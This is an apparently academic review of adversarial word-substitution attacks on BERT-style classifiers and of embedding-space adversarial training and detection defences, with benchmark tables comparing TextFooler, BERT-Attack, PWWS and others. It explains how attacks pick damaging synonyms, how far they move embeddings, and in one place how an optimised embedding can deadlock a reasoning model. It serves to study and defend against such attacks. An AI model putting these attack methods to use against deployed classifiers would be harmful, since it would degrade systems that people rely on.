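We can't tell whether a ball of radius 0.5 would contain a typical token's nearest neighbour, because the median L2 distance could be anywhere from 0.106 to 1.2. If the coordinate differences between two embeddings roughly follow a bell curve, the L2 norm is about four times the L-infinity norm, which would put the median near 0.4. The ball might then contain the nearest neighbour of many tokens, but two swaps of that size in one text would have a combined length of about 0.57 and fall outside it.

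These distances are a lower limit for a real attack, because the nearest token may be a fragment, a numeral or an unrelated word, and an attacker's preferred synonym is at least as far away. But BERT-tiny is much smaller than the models in the usual benchmarks, whose embedding tables may have different distances between tokens.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a small classifier against L-infinity shifts of every embedding. It states that such shifts capture synonym substitutions, but adds that relating the radius to actual edits requires calibration. Whether a ball contains synonyms depends on its radius and the embedding table as well as its shape. In BERT-tiny, for instance, an L-infinity ball of radius below 0.030 around any token's embedding would contain none of that token's synonyms.

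### Shifted vectors and the nearest real token

Another approach is to shift a vector and see which token it ends up closest to. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* tried this on a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2 and found that every nearest token stayed the same. The researchers took texts from six tasks, including emotion detection, news classification and summarisation, and shifted the embeddings by one gradient step with an L2 budget of 0.1 for the whole text. They then looked up the token with the highest cosine similarity to each shifted vector.

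The average shift was between 0.038 and 0.057 for a whole text and below 0.008 for a single token. Even in the closest case, the shifted vector's similarity to its original token exceeded its similarity to the best alternative by 0.073. A shift this small barely changes a vector's direction, so the similarity to the original token was presumably still close to 1, and the similarity to the alternative was at most about 0.93. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity are 0.38 of their length apart.

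The test supports the view that a ball of radius 0.1 is small compared with the gaps between tokens. But it does not measure the length of a swap, and an unchanged token is a weak result because a vector has to travel at least half the way to another token before that token becomes the nearest. The test also followed only the directions that raised the loss most, and another direction might reach a neighbour sooner. The paper warns against treating the lookup as a substitution attack, and it tests real synonym swaps and typing errors separately.

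A large enough shift changes the nearest token. Formento and colleagues ran FreeLB++ for about 30 steps with a step size of 5, which allows a total movement of up to about 150. When they looked up the nearest tokens for a perturbed news item about the golfer Tiger Woods, "Already lost out on the majors" had become "strong lost partners love the majors". The perturbation was large enough to change the words, but its direction did not preserve their meaning. A wider ball can contain synonyms, but a gradient step inside it won't necessarily lead to one.

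In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised an input vector until it disrupted a model's reasoning. The disruption disappeared when they replaced the vector with the embedding of the nearest real token. They found that this replacement often moved the vector too far to preserve its effect.

They also tried to make the vector more tolerant by adding random noise while they optimised it. The effect still disappeared after the replacement, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per entry, ten times that of the entries in the model's own embedding table. Regularly moving the vector to the nearest token during the optimisation did not help either, nor did using other measures of distance.

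This result concerns the gap between free vectors and tokens, and doesn't measure the distance between a word and its synonym. The optimised vector could move any distance from a real word, so it may have ended up much further from the vocabulary than an ε-ball would allow. The failure also depends on how fragile that effect was, and a classifier's mistake might survive a move of the same length.

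The experiment allows a rough estimate of swap lengths in a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Each token's embedding has 4,096 entries, and the entries across the embedding table had a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the entries average about zero, a typical embedding has a length of 0.02 × √4,096, or about 1.28. The distance between two embeddings of that length depends only on the angle between them.

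| Cosine similarity in the model's own table | Length of one swap | Norm for five swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated directions) | 1.81 | 4.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 2.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.28 |

These are estimates, and real embeddings vary in length, but they suggest that the invented length of 1.0 in the earlier example was reasonable. For one swap to fit in a ball of radius 0.5, the two words would need a cosine similarity above about 0.92 in this model. For a radius of 0.01, they would need a similarity of 0.99997, which means their vectors would be practically identical.

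Claim (c) is therefore safe for radii around 0.01. It is also likely to hold at 0.5 for most attacks that replace several words, if the radius limits the total change across the text. It is least certain at a radius of 0.5 or more when the attack swaps a single word for a close synonym, or when the radius applies to each word separately. Claim (b) is right that the length of the move depends on the pair of words, but "large" is meaningless without a stated radius.

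### When a replacement has a different number of tokens

So far, each word has been one token. BERT and most later models split less common words into fragments, so one word can take up several columns of X. If an attacker replaces a two-token word with another two-token word, two columns change, and the length of the swap is the square root of the sum of the squared distances the two columns move. Swaps involving rare words therefore tend to be longer.

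The replacement may also have more or fewer tokens than the original. Suppose a model represents "perfect" as one token but splits "spotless" into "spot" and "less". Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" then turns a 20-token text into a 21-token one. Zhu and colleagues add δ to the matrix X, so δ must have as many columns as X and cannot turn a 20-column matrix into a 21-column one. The norm cannot measure the size of this swap, because one matrix cannot be subtracted from the other.

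Adding a blank column to the end of the shorter text makes subtraction possible but misaligns the words after the swap. If the swap is at position 5, each later word moves one place to the right, and the subtraction compares it with its neighbour. With the estimate of 1.81 for unrelated tokens, the mismatches at positions 6 to 20 alone would give a norm of about 7. Nearly all of that would come from the shift, since the attacker replaced only one word.

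Placing the blank next to the swapped word keeps the other words aligned, but the distance then depends on which vector stands for the blank, and there is no natural choice. The later tokens also have different position vectors in the two inputs, so these no longer cancel. Neither method gives the size of a perturbation that embedding-space training could have applied.

The definition in *InfoBERT* compares the original and altered text word by word, in order. This works for older models that store one vector per dictionary word. Models that split words into tokens also need a rule for comparing one token with two. Misspellings raise the same problem, because changing a letter often splits a single-token word into several tokens. TextBugger's inserted spaces can have the same effect.

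A ball around X contains only inputs with as many columns as X, so a swap that changes the number of tokens is outside it at every radius. A wider ball, such as the one in FreeLB++, can include swaps that move the input farther, but only if they keep the number of tokens the same. Claim (b) is inaccurate for swaps that change the number of tokens, because they add no perturbation of any size, but they still support the conclusion that Formento and colleagues draw from it.

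## What gradient-based training inside a ball covers

Claim (c) compares the length of a word swap with ε, but a method with radius ε does not necessarily train on perturbations of length ε. Their length also depends on the search that produces them, which determines the points in embedding space the model learns from.

### The inner loop of PGD and FreeLB

Most of these methods search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues established as the standard choice for images. (The search climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) In the version that Zhu and colleagues describe for text, training on one example works like this:

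1. Add a small random perturbation δ₀ to the text's embedding X.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and move the perturbation a fixed distance α in that direction, in which the loss rises fastest.
3. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. This is the projection.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, adjust the model's weights to lower the loss at the final point.

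With g for the gradient and Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

Dividing the gradient by its own length makes every step α long, however steep the loss is. Zhu and colleagues used ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1 for one of their tasks. With those values, and leaving aside the random start, the input is 0.1 from its original position after one step and at most 0.2 after two. A third step could take it to 0.3, but the projection would pull it back to 0.2. From the surface of the ball, further steps can only move the input around the surface or back inside.

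PGD is computationally intensive because each of the K steps requires a full forward and backward pass through the model, and only the final point contributes to the weight update. FreeLB uses the other points too. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the perturbation can also give the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over the K steps and then updates the weights once, so the model learns from points at several distances from X.

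FreeLB computes each weight gradient before it moves the perturbation, so it never trains on the last point it reaches. Zhu and colleagues used two steps for four of the eight tasks whose settings they list together. On those four tasks, the model trained on the random starting point and a point one step away.

Training uses only a few points per text in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, and later passes through the data add little variety. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, compared the perturbations that a one-step search found for the same text in successive passes. The signs of their entries agreed in 77% to 97% of dimensions. Training therefore searches in similar directions on each pass and leaves almost all of the ball unexplored.

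Training on the points that gradient ascent reaches is enough to cover the ball if those points have the highest loss in it, because the loss everywhere else is then lower. Mądry and colleagues tested this on images by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several examples. The searches ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. For text, Zhu and colleagues ran PGD from 100 random starts in a ball whose radius was 1% of the input's norm, and it converged to almost the same loss each time. Neither test rules out an isolated point that gradients do not lead to and where the loss is much higher, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge.

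### How far the search can go

The projection limits the perturbation to ε, and t steps can add at most tα to the length of the random start, so

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \min\big(\epsilon,\; \|\delta_0\| + t\alpha\big)$$

Li and colleagues' limit of tα leaves out the random start, which can account for much of the distance in FreeLB. Zhu and colleagues draw each entry of δ₀ uniformly between −ε and ε and divide it by the square root of the number of entries. For a text with thousands of entries, the length of δ₀ is then very close to 0.58ε.

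The experiments on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, used ε = 0.6 and two gradient steps of 0.1 each. The random start is about 0.35 long, and the two steps bring the total to 0.55 at most, so the search normally doesn't reach the surface of the ball. Raising ε to 6 would lengthen the random start, but the gradient steps would still cover only 0.2. If the random start also stayed the same, the larger ε would have no effect.

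Most of Zhu and colleagues' settings are also much closer to Formento and colleagues' figure for the usual radius than to Li and colleagues', which disagrees with it. For the eight tasks Zhu and colleagues list together, ε ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. They report an ε of 0.01 for only one task, a small test of pronoun resolution.

### The benchmark that removed the ball

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences on BERT, using AG News and the IMDB reviews. They attacked each model with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack under the same limits and measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 random test texts. PGD and FreeLB do not need a synonym list. Li and colleagues gave the defences that do a different list from the attacker's, because a real defender cannot choose the attacker's words.

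One of the eleven was the team's own variant, FreeLB++. Li and colleagues removed the projection, so FreeLB++ has no ball, although others describe it as FreeLB with a larger ε. They also increased the number of steps to 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Only the steps and the random start limit how far the perturbation can move.

| Training method, AG News | Unaltered texts | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
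|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

FreeLB++ was the best of the eleven against TextFooler and TextBugger, and no other defence had higher accuracy on unaltered texts. A defence that trained on texts from real attacks came second against TextFooler, with 38.6%. But against BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than ordinary FreeLB and clearly worse than RanMASK, which averages the model's output over randomly altered copies of the text. RanMASK reached 49.5%. On IMDB, FreeLB++ came first against all three attacks. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 45.3%, compared with 10.3% for the undefended model and 29.4% for FreeLB.

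To find out what the ball contributed, Li and colleagues also varied ε for PGD and FreeLB on AG News:

| Limit ε | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Raising the radius ε helped only while the projection was shortening the perturbations, which it no longer did at ε = 1. Removing the projection raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler to 45.8%, and FreeLB++, with its 30 steps, reached 51.5%. Most of FreeLB++'s improvement over ordinary FreeLB therefore seems to come from removing the projection. Under BERT-Attack, removing the projection did not help FreeLB.

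More steps helped only up to a point. Accuracy on unaltered texts peaked at 5 steps, and accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without projection. Li and colleagues suggest that a short search explores too little of the space around a text to prepare the model for a strong attack, and that a long one produces examples that no longer resemble the original.

These results support part of Formento and colleagues' case, since a tight limit did make the training less effective. But their argument about ε does not literally apply to FreeLB++, which they list among the methods it covers, because FreeLB++ has no projection and so no ε for an attack to exceed.

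### Why a ball with no other words in it can still help

When Li and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.1 in PGD training, accuracy under TextFooler doubled. A ball of radius 0.1 around a whole text probably contains few other texts, if any, judging by the gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured in BERT-tiny. The model therefore improved on word swaps that its training almost certainly did not reach.

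A likely explanation is that the training flattens the loss around each text. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, studied this effect in image classifiers. Let L(X) be the loss at X and g its gradient there. If the loss were a perfectly straight slope, a perturbation δ would change it by δᵀg. Qin and colleagues measure the largest departure from that straight line within the ball:

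$$\gamma(\epsilon, X) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left|L(X+\delta) - L(X) - \delta^{\top} g\right|$$

For every perturbation in the ball, it follows that

$$|L(X+\delta) - L(X)| \;\le\; |\delta^{\top} g| + \gamma(\epsilon, X) \;\le\; \|\delta\|\,\|g\| + \gamma(\epsilon, X)$$

The second inequality holds for the L2 norm. The change in loss is at most the slope times the distance, plus a term for curvature. HotFlip also uses δᵀg to estimate the damage from each swap and rank the swaps, so a smaller gradient reduces those estimates.

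Training inside a small ball can help with a distant word by reducing the slope of the loss. Take an invented example with two labels and the usual loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label. A model that is 95% confident has a loss of 0.05, and its answer flips when the loss passes 0.69. Suppose that a word swap moves the embedding a distance of 1.0 in the direction of steepest increase, and that the loss rises linearly along the way. With a slope of 1.0, the loss reaches 1.05 and the answer flips. If training has reduced the slope to 0.3, the loss reaches only 0.35 and the model is still 70% confident in the correct label. Training in a ball of radius 0.1 could reduce the slope this much without ever computing the loss at the new word.

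But the bound covers the swap only if the swap lies in the ball. For a swap of length d > ε, the curvature term must be γ(d, X), the largest departure from a straight line within radius d. This is at least as large as γ(ε, X) because it is a maximum over a larger set, and training inside the smaller ball does not limit how much larger it is. The loss may stay nearly flat up to ε and then rise steeply. Flatness near the text makes it more plausible that the model withstands a distant swap, but does not guarantee it.

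Zhu and colleagues measured flatness for a larger relative of BERT. They ran 2,000 steps of PGD around each text to find the greatest rise in loss, and compared models only on texts that all of them classified correctly. On three language tasks, FreeLB reduced the median rise by 41%, 65% and 77% compared with ordinary training. Training with PGD reduced the rise on two of the tasks, but on the third, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the rise was 21 times as large as for the undefended model.

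Training with too few PGD steps can also make the loss surface look flatter than it is. Qin and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with one or two steps had a very uneven loss surface, with γ around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps. The gradient is a poor guide on an uneven surface, so a short search misses harmful perturbations. TextFooler would avoid this problem because it tries each candidate word and checks the model's output.

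Language models seem less prone to this problem. Yang and colleagues compared perturbations from one gradient step with those from several on IMDB reviews, and they had the same sign in more than 90% of dimensions. The two methods would be unlikely to agree so closely if the gradient changed direction sharply over the length of the perturbation.

### Results with small perturbations

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compares gradient-based training on small embedding perturbations with training on altered texts. It limits the perturbations' L2 norm to 0.003, less than a third of the smallest radius in Li and colleagues' table, and uses three gradient steps.

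Their PGD model was the most accurate on unaltered film reviews and also beat ordinary BERT on a set of reviews from another source. As a defence, it helped against one attack but not another. TextFooler's success rate was higher against the PGD model than against ordinary BERT, rising from 82.1% to 87.8% on one-sentence reviews and from 80.6% to 94.7% on IMDB. The success rate of A2T, a gradient-guided attack, fell from 33.8% to 20.9% on the one-sentence reviews and from 59.5% to 43.0% on IMDB.

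The contrast may arise because the training weakened the gradients that A2T relies on but had little effect on the loss at the replacement words. Altinisik and colleagues concluded that embedding-space training was best for accuracy on ordinary texts and that defending against attacks required training on altered texts. Because the radius was so small, their results cannot show what a longer search would have achieved.

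Yang and colleagues made a stronger case for embedding-space training as a defence. Their method, FAT, takes a single gradient step of length 0.2, without projection. It starts from a small random perturbation with the same signs as the one it found for that text in the previous pass. Because a single step takes little compute, FAT can make 30 passes through the data with the compute that five-step PGD uses for 10.

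| Accuracy under TextFooler | No defence | PGD | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 20.5% | 37.2% | 62.3% |
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 70.8% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.3% | 28.1% | 48.3% |

Yang and colleagues took the figures for the other two columns from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. They also used the attacks' default settings, which makes these numbers hard to compare with those in Li and colleagues' benchmark. But the improvement also held against a white-box attack that uses gradients to search for altered texts. Under that attack, accuracy on AG News was 0.4% for the undefended model and 26.5% for the FAT model.

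FAT moves the embedding of the whole text by at most 0.25. If word swaps in BERT are anywhere near as long as the estimates for the larger Llama model, most would move the input several times farther than that. The result therefore seems to conflict with the idea that training protects a model only up to the distance it covers. The new way of starting the search explains little of the gain, because the method still reached 60.8% on AG News with an ordinary random start. The number of passes seems more important, since accuracy under attack rose quickly early in training and levelled off or declined slightly after about 30 passes.

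Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy under attack was highest at ε = 0.2 and fell markedly as they raised ε towards 1. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' table, in which the largest radius did best against TextFooler, because ε has a different role in each method. Li and colleagues used it as a limit, which the search never reached when ε was 1. In FAT, ε is the length of the step itself, so setting it to 1 moves the input by about 1. Both papers found that perturbations can become too long to be useful.

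In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used one-step PGD in embedding space to train models that rank search results or score the answers of other language models. They compared it with training on misspellings, on HotFlip's token swaps and on texts with inserted sentences. Training with one method often failed to protect against other attacks. Combining methods worked better than using any one method alone, even against the attack that method was meant to stop. PGD did not protect models well against inserted text, which changes the number of tokens and so always falls outside the ball.

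### Where long searches end up

A longer search moves further from the original embedding, but it moves in directions that increase the loss, which need not lead to a synonym. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, found that ordinary adversarial perturbations barely matched the direction of any word. For "practise", the closest match was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY".

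They then restricted each perturbation to a mixture of the directions towards the ten nearest words. This reduced the error rate slightly on unaltered IMDB reviews, from 6.12% to 6.08%, and from 15.84% to 14.24% on another set of reviews. The perturbations were easier to interpret, but some pointed towards words that changed the meaning. In one positive review, the perturbation of "better" pointed towards "worse", which could reverse the correct label.

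A long FreeLB++ run can end far from real text. When Formento and colleagues ran one on a news item about Tiger Woods, its last sentence, "Next up could be his No. 1 ranking", became a string that included "xiao ko" and ended in "ranking to won". A model that trains on this point still learns to give it the original label, although little of the original text is left. TextFooler's version of the same item stayed readable, but it replaced golf's "majors" with "commandant", apparently because "major" is also an army rank.

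Formento and colleagues report that too many steps cause frequent token changes of this kind and make the training less effective. This agrees with the decline Li and colleagues saw beyond 30 steps. FreeLB++ also performed much worse in Formento and colleagues' comparison than in the earlier benchmark.

The Tiger Woods example is extreme, however. It used steps of length 5, whereas Zhu and colleagues used steps of 0.025 to 0.15 for their eight main tasks. Thirty steps of those lengths would move the perturbation at most 0.75 to 4.5 from its random start, spread over the whole text, compared with 150 in the example. The example shows that a long enough search can reach unrelated tokens, but it does not show that FreeLB++ normally searches that far.

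The search can also use gradients to choose among possible text inputs. *Small Data, Big Noise* adds such a step to its embedding-space training to handle misspellings. It lists every version of a sentence with one changed character, uses the gradient to choose the most harmful one, and trains the model on that text.

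## Whether substituted texts lie in a region the model has not seen

Claim (d) says that word swaps move the input to regions the model has not seen in training. Formento and colleagues give the example of a film review that praises an actress in "a big, juicy role". Replacing "juicy" with "fecund" changed BERT's prediction from positive to negative. The altered review is new to the model in some respects and familiar in others, so whether the claim is true depends on what "unseen" means.

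### Three meanings of "unseen"

An input may count as unseen in any of three senses. It may lie outside the epsilon-ball around every training text. Texts like it may be rare in the training data, either because its words are unusual or because they seldom appear together. Or its features, the numbers the model computes in its later layers, may be far from those of any training text.

Almost every new text lies outside all the training balls. Two unrelated news items of 44 words differ at nearly every position. If unrelated tokens are 1.81 apart, as estimated earlier for a Llama model, the two items' embeddings are about 12 apart, far beyond the reach of a ball of radius 0.5 around either one. Yet in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, BERT trained with FreeLB classified 94.7% of unaltered news items correctly. Being outside every ball therefore cannot by itself explain why a model fails.

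The replacement word is rarely new to the model either. Of the 65,713 words in TextFooler's counter-fitted vectors, 32% are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary, and BERT splits the rest into fragments that also appeared in its pretraining data. The combination of the word with its neighbours or with the correct label may be new.

### Rare words and rare combinations

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often replaced words and their substitutes occur in a classifier's training data. They attacked RoBERTa with PWWS, a genetic attack, and two simpler methods that pick random words to replace. One inserts a random WordNet synonym, and the other inserts the synonym that changes the model's confidence most. RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews was 93.4%. The counts below convert the paper's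 average logarithms back into occurrences.

| Method | Typical count, replaced word | Typical count, substitute | Accuracy after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 2,000 | 30 | 87.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 2,000 | 37 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 670 | 40 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 990 | 81 | 41.0% |

All four methods replaced common words with much rarer ones. But random synonyms were at least as rare as the most damaging ones, and the model's accuracy was 46 points higher with the random ones. So most of the damage came from trying synonyms on the model and keeping the most harmful, not from their rarity.

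A substituted word can be common in the training data and still form rare pairs with its neighbours. In an example from *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an attack replaced "impressed", which occurred 6 times in the training data, with "stunning", which occurred 22 times, but the word pairs that "stunning" formed with its neighbours never occurred there. Across six attacks, three models and two datasets, 91% of the attacked texts had a lower average word frequency than their originals, and 94% had a lower average word-pair frequency.

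These percentages do not show that rarity causes the errors, since random synonyms also tend to be rare. Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by making random substitutions in IMDB reviews. A small neural network was less confident in the correct label when the substitutions lowered word frequency than when they raised it.

They also used word-pair frequencies in place of gradients during adversarial training. Both versions trained the model on mixtures of a word's embedding and those of its allowed replacements. The usual gradient version shifted each mixture in the direction that raised the loss, and the frequency version shifted it towards replacements that formed rare word pairs. On IMDB, average accuracy under attack was 10.7% without a defence, 68.2% with gradients and 69.3% with word-pair frequencies. The gradient version also exposed the model to more rare combinations. Training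 on shifted vectors can therefore cover such combinations if the region it searches includes the replacement words.

Mozes and colleagues' method, FGWS, repairs attacked texts by replacing rare words with more frequent ones of similar meaning. It flags a text as an attack if the replacements sharply lower the model's confidence in its answer. The PWWS attack had turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa classified as negative. FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa classified the text as positive again. On IMDB, FGWS raised accuracy on texts altered by PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%. It detected 76.4% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews.

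This success fits the view that rare words cause errors, but replacing a word the attacker chose carefully might undo the attack even if the new word is no more common. Mozes and colleagues also limited the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the originals. This restriction made the attacks much weaker, but it also left fewer candidate words.

Both papers count only the data used to train the classifier for its task. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on far more text, so a word pair that is absent from a set of film reviews may still have appeared in pretraining.

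### SemRoDe's feature measurements

Formento and colleagues looked for signs in the model's features that attacked texts were unfamiliar to it. To compare original and attacked film reviews, they combined BERT's final outputs for all the tokens of each review into one list of 768 numbers. They plotted these lists with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat page and tries to keep close neighbours together. For ordinary BERT, they describe four groups of points, with one group of original reviews and one of attacked reviews for each label.

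They also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that the points of one group have to travel to take up the positions of the other. For two groups of n points, h₁ to hₙ and h′₁ to h′ₙ, it is

$$W = \min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\|h_i - h'_{\pi(i)}\right\|$$

where π pairs each point in one group with a different point in the other. If one group lies at 0 and 1 on a line and the other at 3 and 4, the distance is 3. Formento and colleagues describe the distance between original and attacked reviews as high before training. It fell as they trained the model to bring the two groups together.

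The evidence for separate regions is weaker than it looks in the plots. t-SNE distorts distances, and Formento and colleagues note that it shows the alignment poorly. After training, the plot contains fewer attacked points partly because the model classified 118 more of them correctly, and these count among the original groups. The fall in the Wasserstein distance is also unsurprising, because the training minimised a closely related distance. A "high" distance is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the distance between original reviews and copies with randomly substituted synonyms.

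Formento and colleagues also selected the attacked reviews for lowering the model's confidence, which they acknowledge drives the two groups apart. A successful attack has to move the features in any case. Their classifier computes a score s(h) = w·h + b from the features h and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. If an attack changes the features to h′ and the answer from positive to negative, then

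$$\|h - h'\| \;\ge\; \frac{s(h)}{\|w\|}$$

The features must move at least this far even if the new text is ordinary. Rewriting the review as a sincere complaint would also move them. The shift may therefore just be the misclassification, measured in the features before the model outputs a label.

The Wasserstein distance partly addresses this objection because it does not depend on the labels. If attacked positive reviews landed where ordinary negative ones lie, and vice versa, the attacked and ordinary reviews as a whole would occupy the same positions and the distance would be close to zero. A large distance therefore means that attacks do more than swap the positions of positive and negative reviews. The attacked reviews may, however, gather near the boundary between the labels, since an attack usually stops as soon as the model's prediction changes.

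SemRoDe's training also separates distance at the input from distance in the later layers. Formento and colleagues froze BERT's first eleven layers, presumably including the embedding table, so the distance between a word's embedding and its substitute's was the same before and after training. Accuracy under TextFooler still rose from 13.8% to 39.0%.

### Random swaps and the manifold of ordinary texts

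In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) made the comparison with random synonyms that SemRoDe lacks. They assumed that the features of natural texts lie close to a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A curved sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

To approximate this surface, they trained a generator to produce feature vectors resembling those of real texts. Since these features form separate clusters, the generator can produce a surface in several pieces. For a new text with features t, the method picks the piece the text most probably belongs to, generates random points on it and takes the one closest to t, written t̂. The distance from the text to the surface is ‖t − t̂‖.

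On IMDB, texts that BERT-Attack had altered were clearly further from the surface than the originals for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another language model of similar size. But when Nguyen and Luu replaced the same share of words with random synonyms, the distances were almost the same as for the originals. Random synonyms also move the input from one word's embedding to another's, so whether the features are unusual depends on which words the attacker chooses, not just on whether the input leaves a small ball.

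Nguyen and Luu turned the method into a defence by passing t̂ to the classifier instead of t. Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point in every test, while accuracy under attack rose considerably:

| Model and data | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 39.2% → 70.0% | 27.9% → 50.0% | 39.0% → 55.2% |
| BERT, IMDB | 6.5% → 38.7% | 2.3% → 44.2% | 1.0% → 33.7% |
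| RoBERTa, IMDB | 4.4% → 60.5% | 1.0% → 66.8% | 0.1% → 51.6% |

These gains suggest that movement away from the surface contributes to the errors, because undoing it often restores the right answer. The surface's shape also matters, since BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB fell from 33.7% to 4.3% when the generator could produce only one connected piece.

However, matching the text's features more closely did not improve the defence. When Nguyen and Luu refined the random points with gradient steps, accuracy under the same attack was between 26.5% and 33.1%. Some of the protection may therefore come from choosing t̂ coarsely and at random, which could hide the small changes in confidence that guide an attacker's search.

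### Detecting substituted texts

A detector can show whether attacked texts differ from ordinary ones in ways unrelated to the model's answer. Raina and Gales trained a linear classifier to separate original from attacked texts using their last-layer features. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are attacks with the share of attacks that the classifier flags. With equal numbers of original and attacked texts, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67.

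On four classification tasks, their detector scored between 0.80 and 0.95, and FGWS between 0.76 and 0.89. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, scored at most 0.69, hardly better than flagging every text.

Raina and Gales then examined which directions in feature space their detector relied on. The classifier's answer depended mostly on the few directions in which the features of ordinary texts vary most. The traces of an attack, which they call residue, were clearest in directions in which those features vary less and which have little influence on the answer. So the attack shifts the features in ways that go beyond changing the classifier's answer. The detector's score on AG News also supports this. The attack changed only 65% of the initially correct answers, so a detector that caught only texts with changed answers could score no more than about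 0.8, while theirs scored 0.95.

But the attacks in this test were unusually heavy, replacing up to 40 words in news items that average 44 words. The detector was also trained on attacked texts, and a classifier can learn to tell two groups apart even if both are familiar. A measure of distance from the training data, which needs no examples of attacks, scored only 0.77 to 0.78.

Raina and Gales also compared word swaps with small gradient-guided shifts of the embeddings, limited to 0.1 in each coordinate. On a set of tweets, the swaps fooled the model 77% of the time and the small shifts 73%. The swaps moved the input about nine times as far but produced less than twice as much residue. So the distance an input moves is a poor guide to how unusual its features become, and an undefended model can fail even when the input moves only a short distance.

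Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested for unfamiliar features without training on attacks. They reduced the features of the training texts to 100 dimensions, discarded outliers, and estimated the density of the features for each label. They then measured the density around a new text, using the label the model gave it. If the features of an attacked positive review fell among those of ordinary negative reviews, the review would look normal by this test.

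Most successful attacks looked unusual. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary IMDB reviews, the detector caught 96.6% of TextFooler's successes against BERT, but only 66.1% on the short sentences of SST-2. When Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks, detection fell sharply for the subtler attacks, which fail more often. Some of those failed texts are nearly identical to the originals, but the result also fits Nguyen and Luu's finding that a substitution alone need not make the features unusual.

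Yoo and colleagues also tested whether attacked texts look unusual because attacks stop near the boundary between labels. They let TextFooler continue until BERT was at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. The IMDB figures below give the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Attack stops when the answer changes | Attack continues to 90% confidence |
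|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| Word frequency (FGWS) | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Density of features | 97.7% | 94.7% |

The texts became slightly easier to detect from their wording but harder to detect from their features. An attack that continued until the model was 99% confident in the new label evaded the density detector. Its texts also had more grammatical errors and larger changes in meaning, so some may have deserved the new label. The others are a problem for claim (d), because the model misclassified them even though their features lay where training texts are common.

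## Whether training on real substitutions closes the gap

If models fail under word substitution because their training never covered the substituted texts, training on such texts should fix this. Researchers have tried this in several ways, with mixed results.

### Adding attacked texts to the training data

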